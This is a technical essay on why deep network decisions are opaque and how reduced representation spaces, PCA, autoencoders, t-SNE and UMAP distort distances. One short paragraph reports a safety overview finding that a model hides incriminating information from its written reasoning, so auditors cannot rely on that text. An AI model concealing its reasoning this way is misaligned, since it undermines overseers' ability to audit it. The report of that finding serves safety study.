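# The opacity of deep neural networks and the use of distances in reduced representation spaces to explain their decisions

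## Why the decisions of deep networks are hard to explain

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights and adds up the products. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. These networks recognise images, write text and help with medical diagnosis, often very well, yet the people who build them can rarely explain a particular output in ordinary terms. Researchers call this opacity. Some attempts to reduce it treat the numbers inside a layer as the coordinates of a point. Researchers compress those coordinates to a few that a person can plot or measure, then try to explain the output by where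 the point lies and which other points are near it.

### A classifier small enough to print

A hypothetical but ordinary network sorts scanned handwritten digits into 3s, 5s and 8s. Each scan is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer has 100 units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the 784 values by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The second layer has two units, which do the same with the 100 outputs of the first. Three output units then each compute the score for one digit from those two numbers, and the network chooses the digit with the highest score.

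This network has 78,711 weights and constants, which fit in a file of about 300 kilobytes that anyone can open and read. A person could also run the network by hand. At one multiplication a second, a single scan would take about 22 hours. That person would then have the right digit and every step of the arithmetic, but no reason that one could give a child, such as that both loops are closed.

The numbers that a layer outputs for one input are its activations, and the list of them is the layer's representation of that input. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in an *n*-dimensional space, called the layer's representation space. The last layer before the output is the penultimate layer. Here it has only two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, so its representation space is a plane. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the penultimate layer has 2,048 units.

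The step from the penultimate layer to the answer is easy to explain. Suppose training has produced the weights below, and the network maps a scan to the point (1.5, 0.5) in that layer.

| Digit | Weight on *h*₁ | Weight on *h*₂ | Constant | Score at (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The answer is 3. Two digits have equal scores at the border between them. The score for 3 minus the score for 8 is 2*h*₁ − 2, so 3 scores higher than 8 exactly when *h*₁ is above 1. Similarly, 5 scores higher than 8 when *h*₂ is above 1, and 3 scores higher than 5 when *h*₁ is larger than *h*₂. These borders divide the plane into three regions that meet at (1, 1), and the answer depends on which region a scan falls in. This is a linear readout. With 2,048 coordinates the borders are flat surfaces instead of lines, but the rule is the same. Each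 class *k* has a weight vector *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ, and its score is *w*ₖ·*h* + *b*ₖ. The distance from a point to the border between two classes is the difference of their scores divided by the length of the difference of their weight vectors. For the scan above, the distance to the border with 8 is (5 − 4)/2, or 0.5.

The effect of moving the point depends on the direction as well as the distance. Moving it 0.6 to the left changes the answer from 3 to 8, while moving it 0.8 upward leaves the answer at 3.

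So the last step hides nothing. What remains unexplained is why this scan landed at (1.5, 0.5), and what, if anything, *h*₁ measures.

### Which kind of opacity this is

An algorithm can be opaque because a company keeps it secret or because a reader lacks the training to follow it. Neither reason applies to the digit classifier, whose file is open and which uses only school arithmetic. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets both aside to study the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access. For machine learning, she follows Burrell (2016), who attributed this opacity to a mismatch between optimization in very many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. Creel's opening example comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists were considering deep networks to help choose which particle collisions to keep. The sorting procedures there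 keep only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second, and some physicists called the prospect of doing this with a method they could not check a nightmare.

The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque relative to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but the definition also applies to neural networks. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people who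 face it. Humphreys's definition uses the second sense, so a network can become less opaque without changing, because somebody has learned something about it, and any method that explains a finished network relies on this.

In earlier work, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down and inspect each step. Creel objects that inspecting a large program this way could take longer than a human lifetime and, more importantly, that a person could finish and still not know how the steps combine to produce the result. The 22 hours of multiplication described above are a small example of both problems.

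Creel proposes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run on particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. One can trace how every unit in a neural network responds to a new image, and so in a sense know how the code works. Creel argues that functional transparency is still missing, because the trace does not show how much each unit contributed or why another network would classify the image differently.

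Humphreys quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of output, and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. Describing a network by positions in a reduced space is an attempt to supply such concepts by replacing 78,711 numbers, or many billions, with a short rule about a few coordinates. Evidence is needed to show whether the network actually uses that rule or somebody has only imposed it on the activations.

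### What makes the inside hard to read

Part of the difficulty arises because each unit outputs zero when its sum is negative. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of which neurons in language models carry which information, describes such models as a series of dense matrix multiplications and elementwise nonlinearities, which are simple functions like this one, applied to each unit separately. Without the nonlinearities, the three layers of the digit classifier would reduce to a single table of 784 weights per digit, showing how much each pixel counts towards an 8, for example. The nonlinearities make a pixel's effect depend on which of the 100 first-layer units are above zero, which in turn depends on all the other pixels. The first layer alone allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of units on and off, each with its own pixel weights.

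Information also spreads over many units. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* decomposed the activations of a 512-neuron layer in a language model into more than 4,000 features. A feature here is a property of the input that the layer represents, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in representation space. The features included DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, and most could not be seen in the activations of single neurons.

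A single unit may also respond to several unrelated properties, and researchers then call it polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in the penultimate layer of ResNet50. Unit 1929 responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Unit 1506 responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and unit 696 to hedge mazes and toy terriers. The network computes its answer from the units in this layer by a linear rule, so one can look up how much unit 1929 counts towards a class, but one learns only that lipstick or a wild boar counts in the class's favour.

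Researchers have not settled why polysemantic units exist. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works if each feature is rare and a little interference does no harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, compares the result to a two-dimensional projection that mixes several variables, since a single coordinate axis can cut across several meaningful directions. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models and that polysemantic units do not prove it. According to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), such units can also arise in networks with spare capacity, or because the meaningful directions are at right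 angles to one another but rotated away from the axes. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

A neuron that appears to mix unrelated concepts, such as finance and rivers, may only be responding to a word they share, such as "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) separated the effect of a shared word form from that of a shared meaning. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neurons overlapped more for the same word in two senses than for two different words with the same meaning.

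Distances also depend on the choice of axes. If we multiply by ten every weight and constant that feeds *h*₂ in the digit classifier, and divide by ten the three readout weights on *h*₂, every score for every scan stays the same. But two scans that were one unit apart along *h*₂ are now ten apart, and a scan's nearest neighbour may change. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives a more general version, in which the coordinates of three concepts change entirely while the system's visible behaviour stays the same. So a network's behaviour does not by itself determine one correct set of distances, and anyone who explains a decision by distance has to justify how they measure it.

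Single neurons can still be useful. The same paper observes that nonlinearities push networks somewhat towards using the units' own axes, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it matters greatly where neurons are measured. Inside each block of a language model, neurons pass through a nonlinearity, and a matrix then mixes their values together. Earlier researchers had measured after this mixing. When Arora and colleagues measured before it, in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, they needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Around 100 neurons were enough to control that choice. This is good evidence against the blanket claim that neurons cannot be interpreted, but it covers only a choice between two verb forms, and identifying which neurons matter does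 not show what each of them represents.

Reading the reasoning that many language models now write out before they answer is not enough to explain their decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over this text than its predecessor had and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the text.

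### Many networks with the same score

Generalization is how well a network performs on inputs it was not trained on. Developers usually estimate it by holding back part of their data and testing the network on it. The held-back data are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data and resemble them statistically. Out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs in some systematic way, such as another hospital's scanner or another country's handwriting.

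Many different settings of the weights give the same held-out accuracy. Some of them compute the same function. For example, reordering the 100 first-layer units of the digit classifier, along with their weights, does not change its output. Other settings compute functions that differ in important ways. Suppose that all the 8s in the training data came from people with thick pens. One trained network might depend on closed loops and another on thick strokes. Both would score equally well on held-out scans from the same writers, but they would give different answers for an 8 written with a thin pen.

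*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. It shows that such predictors can behave very differently once deployed, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains this formally by noting that training minimises the average error on data from one distribution, so it cannot determine how a predictor behaves on another. Properties that predicted the label in the training data may be irrelevant or misleading in the new distribution.

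This weakens the approach Humphreys once recommended when opacity cannot be removed, which was to treat the system as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Both the loop network and the thick-pen network can perform well on familiar data. Telling them apart before thin pens come into use requires either testing them on the right unfamiliar data or knowing something about the rule each network uses.

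### Two tests for a geometric explanation

We can test a claim that a network's answers depend on a certain region, distance or curve in representation space by prediction and by intervention. The prediction test checks whether the claim correctly predicts the network's behaviour on inputs that were not used to develop it. The intervention test changes the representation inside the running network, moving the point as the claim describes, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

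Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made a closely related distinction for verbal explanations of single neurons. In their observational mode, they check whether a neuron activates on all the texts that fit the explanation and on no others. In their intervention mode, they treat the explanation as a claim that the neuron is a causal link between the concept and the model's behaviour. An explanation can pass the first test and fail the second, as when a neuron activates on every French sentence and on nothing else, but no later computation depends on it. An intervention might also work on the twenty inputs a researcher tried and fail on the next twenty.

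The verb experiment by Arora and colleagues shows both tests at work. Each example pairs two unfinished sentences that differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". The researchers used 300 pairs to choose the neurons that mattered most and kept 40 other pairs for testing. On those 40 they replaced the activation of every neuron outside the chosen set with its average, so that only the chosen neurons still carried information about the particular sentence. They then measured *m*, the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form, and computed

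faithfulness = (*m* with only the chosen neurons intact − *m* with none intact) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with none intact),

with each *m* averaged over the test pairs. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons preserve the whole gap. They also ran the reverse check, averaging out the chosen neurons and leaving the rest alone, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. With about 200 neurons the results came close to the ideal on both measures. The intervention evidence here is strong. The prediction evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 40 test pairs follow the same simple sentence templates as the 300, and success on them says little about the tangled sentences of ordinary prose. A harder version of the prediction test uses out-of-distribution inputs.

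"Faithfulness" is also used more loosely to mean how closely an explanation, or a simplified copy of a network, matches what the network does. An explanation or copy that is highly faithful on one set of inputs may not be on another.

A plot can be convincing without passing either test. Suppose a researcher plots the penultimate layer of an image classifier with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, methods that reduce many coordinates to two or three, and the classes appear as separate clusters. The plot arranges inputs the network has already processed, and it becomes a prediction only when the researcher fixes the map, states which region goes with which output, and places new inputs on it. The plot also doesn't show that the network's answer depends on the gaps between clusters, because the network computes its answer from the full activations, while the plotting method works on a copy of them. The gaps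 may reflect differences that don't affect the readout. In the digit classifier, for example, a group of scans near (1.5, 0.5) and another near (1.5, 1.3) would form two separate clusters, but the network would label all of them 3.

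## How features are reduced to a few dimensions and what happens to distances

Any claim that two inputs lie close together, or that a gap separates two clusters, depends on how one measures distance. Most work on representations uses one of two measures. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. For two representations *x* and *y* with *D* activations each, it is

d(*x*, *y*) = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*_D − *y*_D)²).

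Cosine distance compares only the directions of two points *x* and *y* from the origin. It equals 1 − *x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖), where ‖*x*‖ is the Euclidean distance of *x* from the origin. It is 0 when the points lie in the same direction and 1 when their directions are at right angles.

Cosine distance and Euclidean distance can both disagree with the network's labels. In the digit classifier, the points (1.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) lie in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. But the network labels the first a 3 and the second an 8, because the constant of 2 in the score for 8 matters more when the activations are small. The points (1.5, 0.5) and (15, 5) have a Euclidean distance of about 14, yet the network labels both 3.

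### PCA and SVD

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts from each activation its average over all the inputs, which centres the points on the origin. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The reduced coordinates of an input are its positions along the first *k* of these directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the usual way to compute the directions. It factors the table of centred activations, with one row per input, as *X* = *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are the directions, and the squares of the numbers on the diagonal of *S* are proportional to the variance along each direction. Researchers also apply SVD to uncentred activations, and the directions then depend on where the origin is.

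PCA can shorten distances but cannot lengthen them, because the squared distance between two points is a sum of squared differences along all *D* directions, and PCA drops some of the terms. The total of all squared distances between pairs is proportional to the variance, so a reduction that keeps 99% of the variance also keeps 99% of that total. But the lost 1% may come entirely from the pairs that matter.

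Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently around zero, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. The network answers "yes" when the second unit is positive and "no" when it is negative. PCA to one dimension keeps only the first unit, which accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. Inputs at (5, 1) and (5, −1) get opposite answers from the network but have the same reduced coordinate. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the reduced space fails the prediction test, because guessing the answer from the reduced coordinate is no more accurate than chance. It also fails the intervention test, because moving a point along the kept direction never changes the answer.

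So the percentage of variance kept, which papers often report beside a PCA plot, is not evidence that the plot preserves the information behind the network's decision. A better test is to feed the reduced activations back into the network and compare the outputs, as researchers did with the bracket-matching networks discussed later. PCA makes such tests easy because its map is a fixed formula. Researchers can use it to place a new input in the reduced space or compute how moving a point there changes the full activations.

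### Autoencoders

An autoencoder replaces PCA's straight directions with curved ones. An encoder network *f* turns the *D* activations into *k* numbers, which are the reduced coordinates, and a decoder network *g* turns those back into *D* activations. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖². If both networks are linear and the data are centred, the best solution keeps the same directions as PCA. With nonlinear layers, an autoencoder can follow a bent sheet of points that PCA would flatten.

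The loss doesn't include distances between inputs, so the autoencoder need not preserve any particular distance. If the encoder multiplies one of its outputs by ten and the decoder divides it by ten, the reconstruction is unchanged, but the reduced space is stretched tenfold in one direction. An encoder may also place two distant groups close together, provided the decoder can still tell them apart. Because the loss is based on squared errors, an autoencoder with one middle unit would also discard the low-variance unit in the example above. It shares PCA's practical advantage, since the encoder accepts new inputs and the decoder turns a point in the reduced space back into activations that can be put into the network.

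### The same network with different distances

One can rescale any rectified linear unit (ReLU) and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate without altering any output, as with *h*₂ in the digit classifier, whose hidden layers use ReLUs.

We consider a layer with two ReLUs, a query input at (0, 0), and two training inputs, A and B. We then double the first unit's incoming weights and bias, and halve its outgoing weights.

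| Training input | Original position | Distance to query | New position | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| B | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 4) | 4 |

The nearest neighbour switches from A to B, so an explanation of the form "the network gave this answer because the input resembles A" would have to change, even though the network's behaviour stayed the same.

Other distances change in the same way. In the digit classifier, doubling *h*₁ increases the distance between the scan at (1.5, 0.5) and the border between 3 and 8 from 0.5 to 1. Cosine distance stays the same when every unit grows by the same factor, but it changes when only one does. Rescaling can also change which unit PCA keeps. Multiplying the second unit in the PCA example by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 raises its variance from 1 to 10,000. PCA to one dimension then keeps the unit that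 determines the answer and drops the other, and it still keeps 99% of the variance.

Many training procedures penalise the sum of the squared weights, which narrows the choice of these scales. For a ReLU, the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. But this condition concerns the size of the weights, so it gives no reason to think that one unit of distance along *h*₁ matters as much to the decision as one unit along *h*₂.

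Some measures are unaffected by this kind of rescaling. One divides each unit's activation by its standard deviation, but this gives a unit that carries only faint noise as much influence as any other. Another compares the scores that two inputs receive, but two inputs can then look identical even if the network labelled them alike for quite different reasons. The best justification for a choice of distance is therefore that it predicts the network's behaviour better than the alternatives, and this check is most important when an explanation depends on the raw scale of the units.

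### How many dimensions distances need

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the set. A bent wire in a room has intrinsic dimension 1, because the distance along the wire fixes a position on it. To estimate the intrinsic dimension, one can count the points inside a small ball around a point, then double the ball's radius and count again. The count roughly doubles if the points lie along a wire, quadruples if they lie on a sheet, and grows by a factor of 2ᵈ if they fill *d* dimensions. PCA may need more coordinates than the intrinsic dimension because it uses only straight directions. A circle takes up two of these, although one angle locates any point on it. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee an accurate flat picture. The surface of a globe has intrinsic dimension 2, but no flat map preserves all its distances.

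The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that one can keep all the distances approximately, given enough dimensions. For any *n* points and any error ε between 0 and 1, some linear map into *k* dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)‖*x* − *y*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*x* − *y*‖²

for every pair, provided *k* is at least 4 ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3). Such a map is easy to find. If one fills a table of *k* by *D* numbers at random from a normal distribution with variance 1/*k*, it will usually work, and if it does not, one can draw another. The original number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. For 10,000 points and an allowed error of 30% in the squared distances, *k* comes to 1,024.

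The lemma gives a number of dimensions that always suffices, and this number is far more than two. Points of low intrinsic dimension may need many fewer, but the lemma offers no support for relying on distances in a two-dimensional plot. *RNA velocity unraveled*, a paper on gene-activity data, argues that preserving the distances between many cells can require orders of magnitude more than two dimensions, and that PCA distorts these distances too, as nonlinear methods do.

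High-dimensional distances can also be uninformative before reduction. If *D* activations vary independently, the squared distance between two inputs is the sum of *D* independent terms, whose fluctuations largely cancel. For normally distributed activations, the distances between pairs typically differ from their average by about 52% in two dimensions and about 1.6% in 2,000. Researchers call this the concentration of distances. An input's nearest neighbour may be only a few per cent closer than the farthest point, so a little noise can change which point is nearest. The effect is weaker in trained networks because their activations are strongly related and their representations usually have much lower intrinsic dimension. Comparing each input's nearest and average distances is one way to measure how much the effect matters in a given layer.

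### How t-SNE draws a plot

With only two dimensions to work with, van der Maaten and Hinton designed t-SNE in 2008 to keep each point's neighbours and let the longer distances go. The formulas below follow Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. The algorithm first turns the distances from each point *i* into probabilities. The probability that *i* would pick *j* as its neighbour is

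p(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points except *i*. The width σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ at each point until the probabilities are as spread out as they would be over that many equally likely neighbours. It then averages the two directions to get one value per pair, *P*ᵢⱼ = (p(*j*|*i*) + p(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*.

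In the plane, the corresponding value *Q*ᵢⱼ is 1 / (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all pairs. The algorithm moves the points *y* step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *Q*ᵢⱼ).

If two points are close neighbours in the original space, *P* is large, and drawing them far apart makes *Q* small and the loss high. If they are distant, *P* is nearly zero, and so is their term in the loss, wherever they are placed. They still repel each other a little because the *Q* values must add up to 1, but the loss is nearly the same whether they were originally far apart or very far apart. Differences in density are also lost, because the algorithm sets a small σᵢ in crowded regions and a large σᵢ in sparse ones, so a tight cluster and a loose cluster can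 come out about the same size.

t-SNE also provides no formula for placing new points. It positions all *n* points together, so adding one means running it again or approximating the new point's position. A researcher who wants to use a t-SNE plot for the prediction test must first decide how to place new inputs on it.

### How UMAP draws a plot

UMAP, which McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts by linking each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, often 15. A link from *i* to *j* has weight *v*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−(d(*i*, *j*) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ), where ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour gets weight 1 however far away it is, and the algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the weights from *i* add up to log₂ *k*. It then combines the weights from *i* to *j* and from *j* to *i* using the formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs,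 *v*ᵢⱼ = *v*(*j*|*i*) + *v*(*i*|*j*) − *v*(*j*|*i*)*v*(*i*|*j*).

In the plane, a pair at squared distance *s* has weight *w* = 1 / (1 + *as*ᵇ), where *a* and *b* depend on how tightly the user wants points to pack. UMAP's stated loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights,

loss = −Σ [*v*ᵢⱼ log *w*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *w*ᵢⱼ)].

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the second term for every pair would take too long on large datasets, so the program draws a few random points to push away each time it processes a link, and moves the points immediately. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, point out that the result therefore depends on the order of the draws, and that the program does not minimise the stated cross-entropy. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), an earlier analysis of that mismatch, gives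 no guarantee of faithfulness and advises readers to confirm by experiment whatever a UMAP plot suggests.

Like t-SNE, UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbours. Its local scaling also discards differences in density. Every point gets a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour, so an isolated point tends to end up beside a cluster.

### What the plots get wrong

Gaps in a t-SNE plot are unreliable because adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance between different points leaves the plot unchanged. The numerator and the denominator of p(*j*|*i*) are both multiplied by exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, if two clusters have a distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 3 between points in different clusters, adding 1,000 to each squared distance changes these distances to 31.64 and 31.76. Points in different clusters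 are then barely farther apart than points in the same cluster, but the t-SNE plot would still show the same two clusters.

One can always add such a constant by moving each point along a new axis of its own. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that any dataset with clusters has a counterpart with arbitrarily weak clusters and the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They measure cluster strength by the silhouette score, which for each point is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to its own cluster and *b* the average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example above, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.004. They also built such a counterpart for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was very hard to tell from the original's. The two datasets' UMAP plots were also much alike, except that the clusters were in different positions.

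The impostor dataset keeps every point's neighbours in the same order, so the plot is right about which points are closest to which and unreliable only about how much closer they are. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE plot unchanged, which is useful because independent noise in many dimensions adds a nearly constant amount to each one. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plot still showed both clusters.

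However, nearly equal distances make plots fragile. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained strikingly different t-SNE plots depending on the change. In another experiment, they took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot hardly changed. This happens because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to most points than they are to each other. In a single cloud of 2,000 independent activations with variance 1, the centre is about 45 from a typical point, while two typical points are about 63 apart. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE gathers the others around it. UMAP was less affected by one such point, but its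 plot changed shape when the researchers added several.

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) reports an experiment that is more worrying for explaining networks. It used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, to extract features from CIFAR-10 test images and from photographs of textures, which belong to none of the categories. In the t-SNE plot, some of the textures sat inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. In the original feature space, these textures lay in between and resembled both groups. Someone reading the plot would conclude that the network represents them as ordinary deer or trucks, when their features are much less definite.

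Liu and colleagues added one point to a dataset of two overlapping clusters and moved it in a straight line from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. They tracked its position in a t-SNE plot, keeping the rest of the plot fixed. The point jumped from one cluster to the other in the plot between 47% and 48% of the way. A smooth change in the representation can therefore appear as a jump across an empty gap, and a t-SNE plot can make a network look more certain than it is.

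The researchers turned this into a warning score, which measures how far a point moves in the plot when its input changes slightly. On average across the three clusters, a misplaced texture scored higher than a genuine CIFAR-10 image 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The score is useful for flagging misplaced points, but it misses too many to certify a plot as reliable.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE plot can separate one point from the rest by much more than about three times the width of the others, however extreme the point was in the original data. In practice the separation was much smaller. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. With features that the language model RoBERTa computed for 2,225 BBC news articles, adding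 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters in the t-SNE plot intact, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that a third of the points were outliers.

Other recent work examines how stable these plots are. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers change from one run to the next on some datasets, while on others the plots are extremely stable but fit noise. Getting the same clusters from five runs of UMAP is therefore weak evidence that they exist. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE and UMAP were both sensitive to small changes in the data, and that UMAP's distances varied much more than t-SNE's across resampled versions of one dataset, even though their standard quality scores were about the same. Distortion also varies within a single plot.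 In an example from *FADEx* (2026), the true neighbours of one point were scattered widely over the plot, while those of another stayed together.

### How people read the plots, and the case for them

These faults matter more when readers rely on properties that the plots don't preserve. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used plots of this kind to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The reviewers judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing the distances between clusters, their density, or how well classes separate. They found that papers often used the methods for these unsuitable tasks, and that more than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method. Showing how well a neural network separates its classes is a common reason for plotting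 its representations, so the judgement about class separation applies directly to these networks.

The ratings are coarse because they depend mostly on the method and hardly at all on its settings. Jeon and colleagues also rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for spotting outliers, citing a study in which people did this best with those methods. This seems to conflict with the fraud example. Perhaps the plots help people find outliers that remain visibly separate, but not those absorbed into a cluster. If so, an outlier on the plot is worth checking, but a plot without outliers is weak evidence that the data contain none.

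The fiercest dispute has been in biology, where researchers plot the gene activity of single cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes serious distortion, and that the plots do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that Chari and Pachter had used the wrong measures. They concede that the plots do not preserve distances, but find that the plots carry biological information when judged by whether neighbours and known classes stay together. Their view has some theoretical support, since Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. But the proof does not show that clusters seen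 in a plot exist in the original data, which is what someone looking at the plot needs to know.

Defenders also argue that many bad plots come from bad settings. Jeon and colleagues repeat Kobak and co-workers' advice to start t-SNE and UMAP from a PCA layout instead of random positions, which makes the large-scale arrangement more faithful. Liu and colleagues found that low perplexity values break continuous data into small false clusters, and they recommend raising the perplexity until the points most sensitive to tiny changes no longer appear at random places in the plot. On data from 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25, which preserved neighbourhoods better than the value of 3 given by another diagnostic method. But good settings don't remove every fault. At a perplexity of 150, t-SNE still split a smooth rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points in two.

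The remaining defence is to measure the quality of each plot. The commonest measure is trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours:

*T*(*k*) = 1 − [2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1))] Σ (*r*(*i*, *j*) − *k*).

The sum runs over all pairs in which *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* in the plot but not in the original space, and *r*(*i*, *j*) is the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i* in the original space. A score of 1 means the plot shows no false neighbours. Continuity instead penalises true neighbours that the plot has separated. For long distances, researchers often compute a rank correlation between the distances in the original space and those in the plot.

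All three measures use only the order of the original distances. The impostor datasets keep that order exactly, so a plot with greatly exaggerated gaps gets the same scores whether it is compared with the impostor or the real data. High trustworthiness is therefore good evidence about neighbours but provides no evidence about the size of a gap. Machado dos Reis (2026), in *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, concludes more broadly that such metrics behave like summary statistics and cannot fully establish whether a projection shows patterns that exist in the data. The simplest remedy for gaps is to compute the silhouette score or the distances in the original space and print them beside the plot.

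Even a plot that passed all these checks would only reproduce the distances it was given. Euclidean distances between raw activations depend on the arbitrary scales of the units and may be dominated by activations that don't affect the decision. DeepView instead measures the distance between two inputs by how much the classifier's output changes between them, and draws the plot from those distances.

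## Drawing an image classifier's decisions as a two-dimensional map

A classifier's decision boundaries are the borders between its answers. In the digit classifier's two-unit layer, they are lines on a plane, so one can draw them directly. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the boundaries between such images are surfaces in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Researchers have tried to make flat maps of these surfaces by compressing the space or cutting a plane through it.

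### Plots of hidden layers before and after training

By 2016, researchers were already publishing t-SNE plots of hidden layers, mostly to show that a network worked. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues studied what one can learn from these plots. They trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). For each dataset, they used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They then ran 2,000 test images through each network and plotted the activations of one layer.

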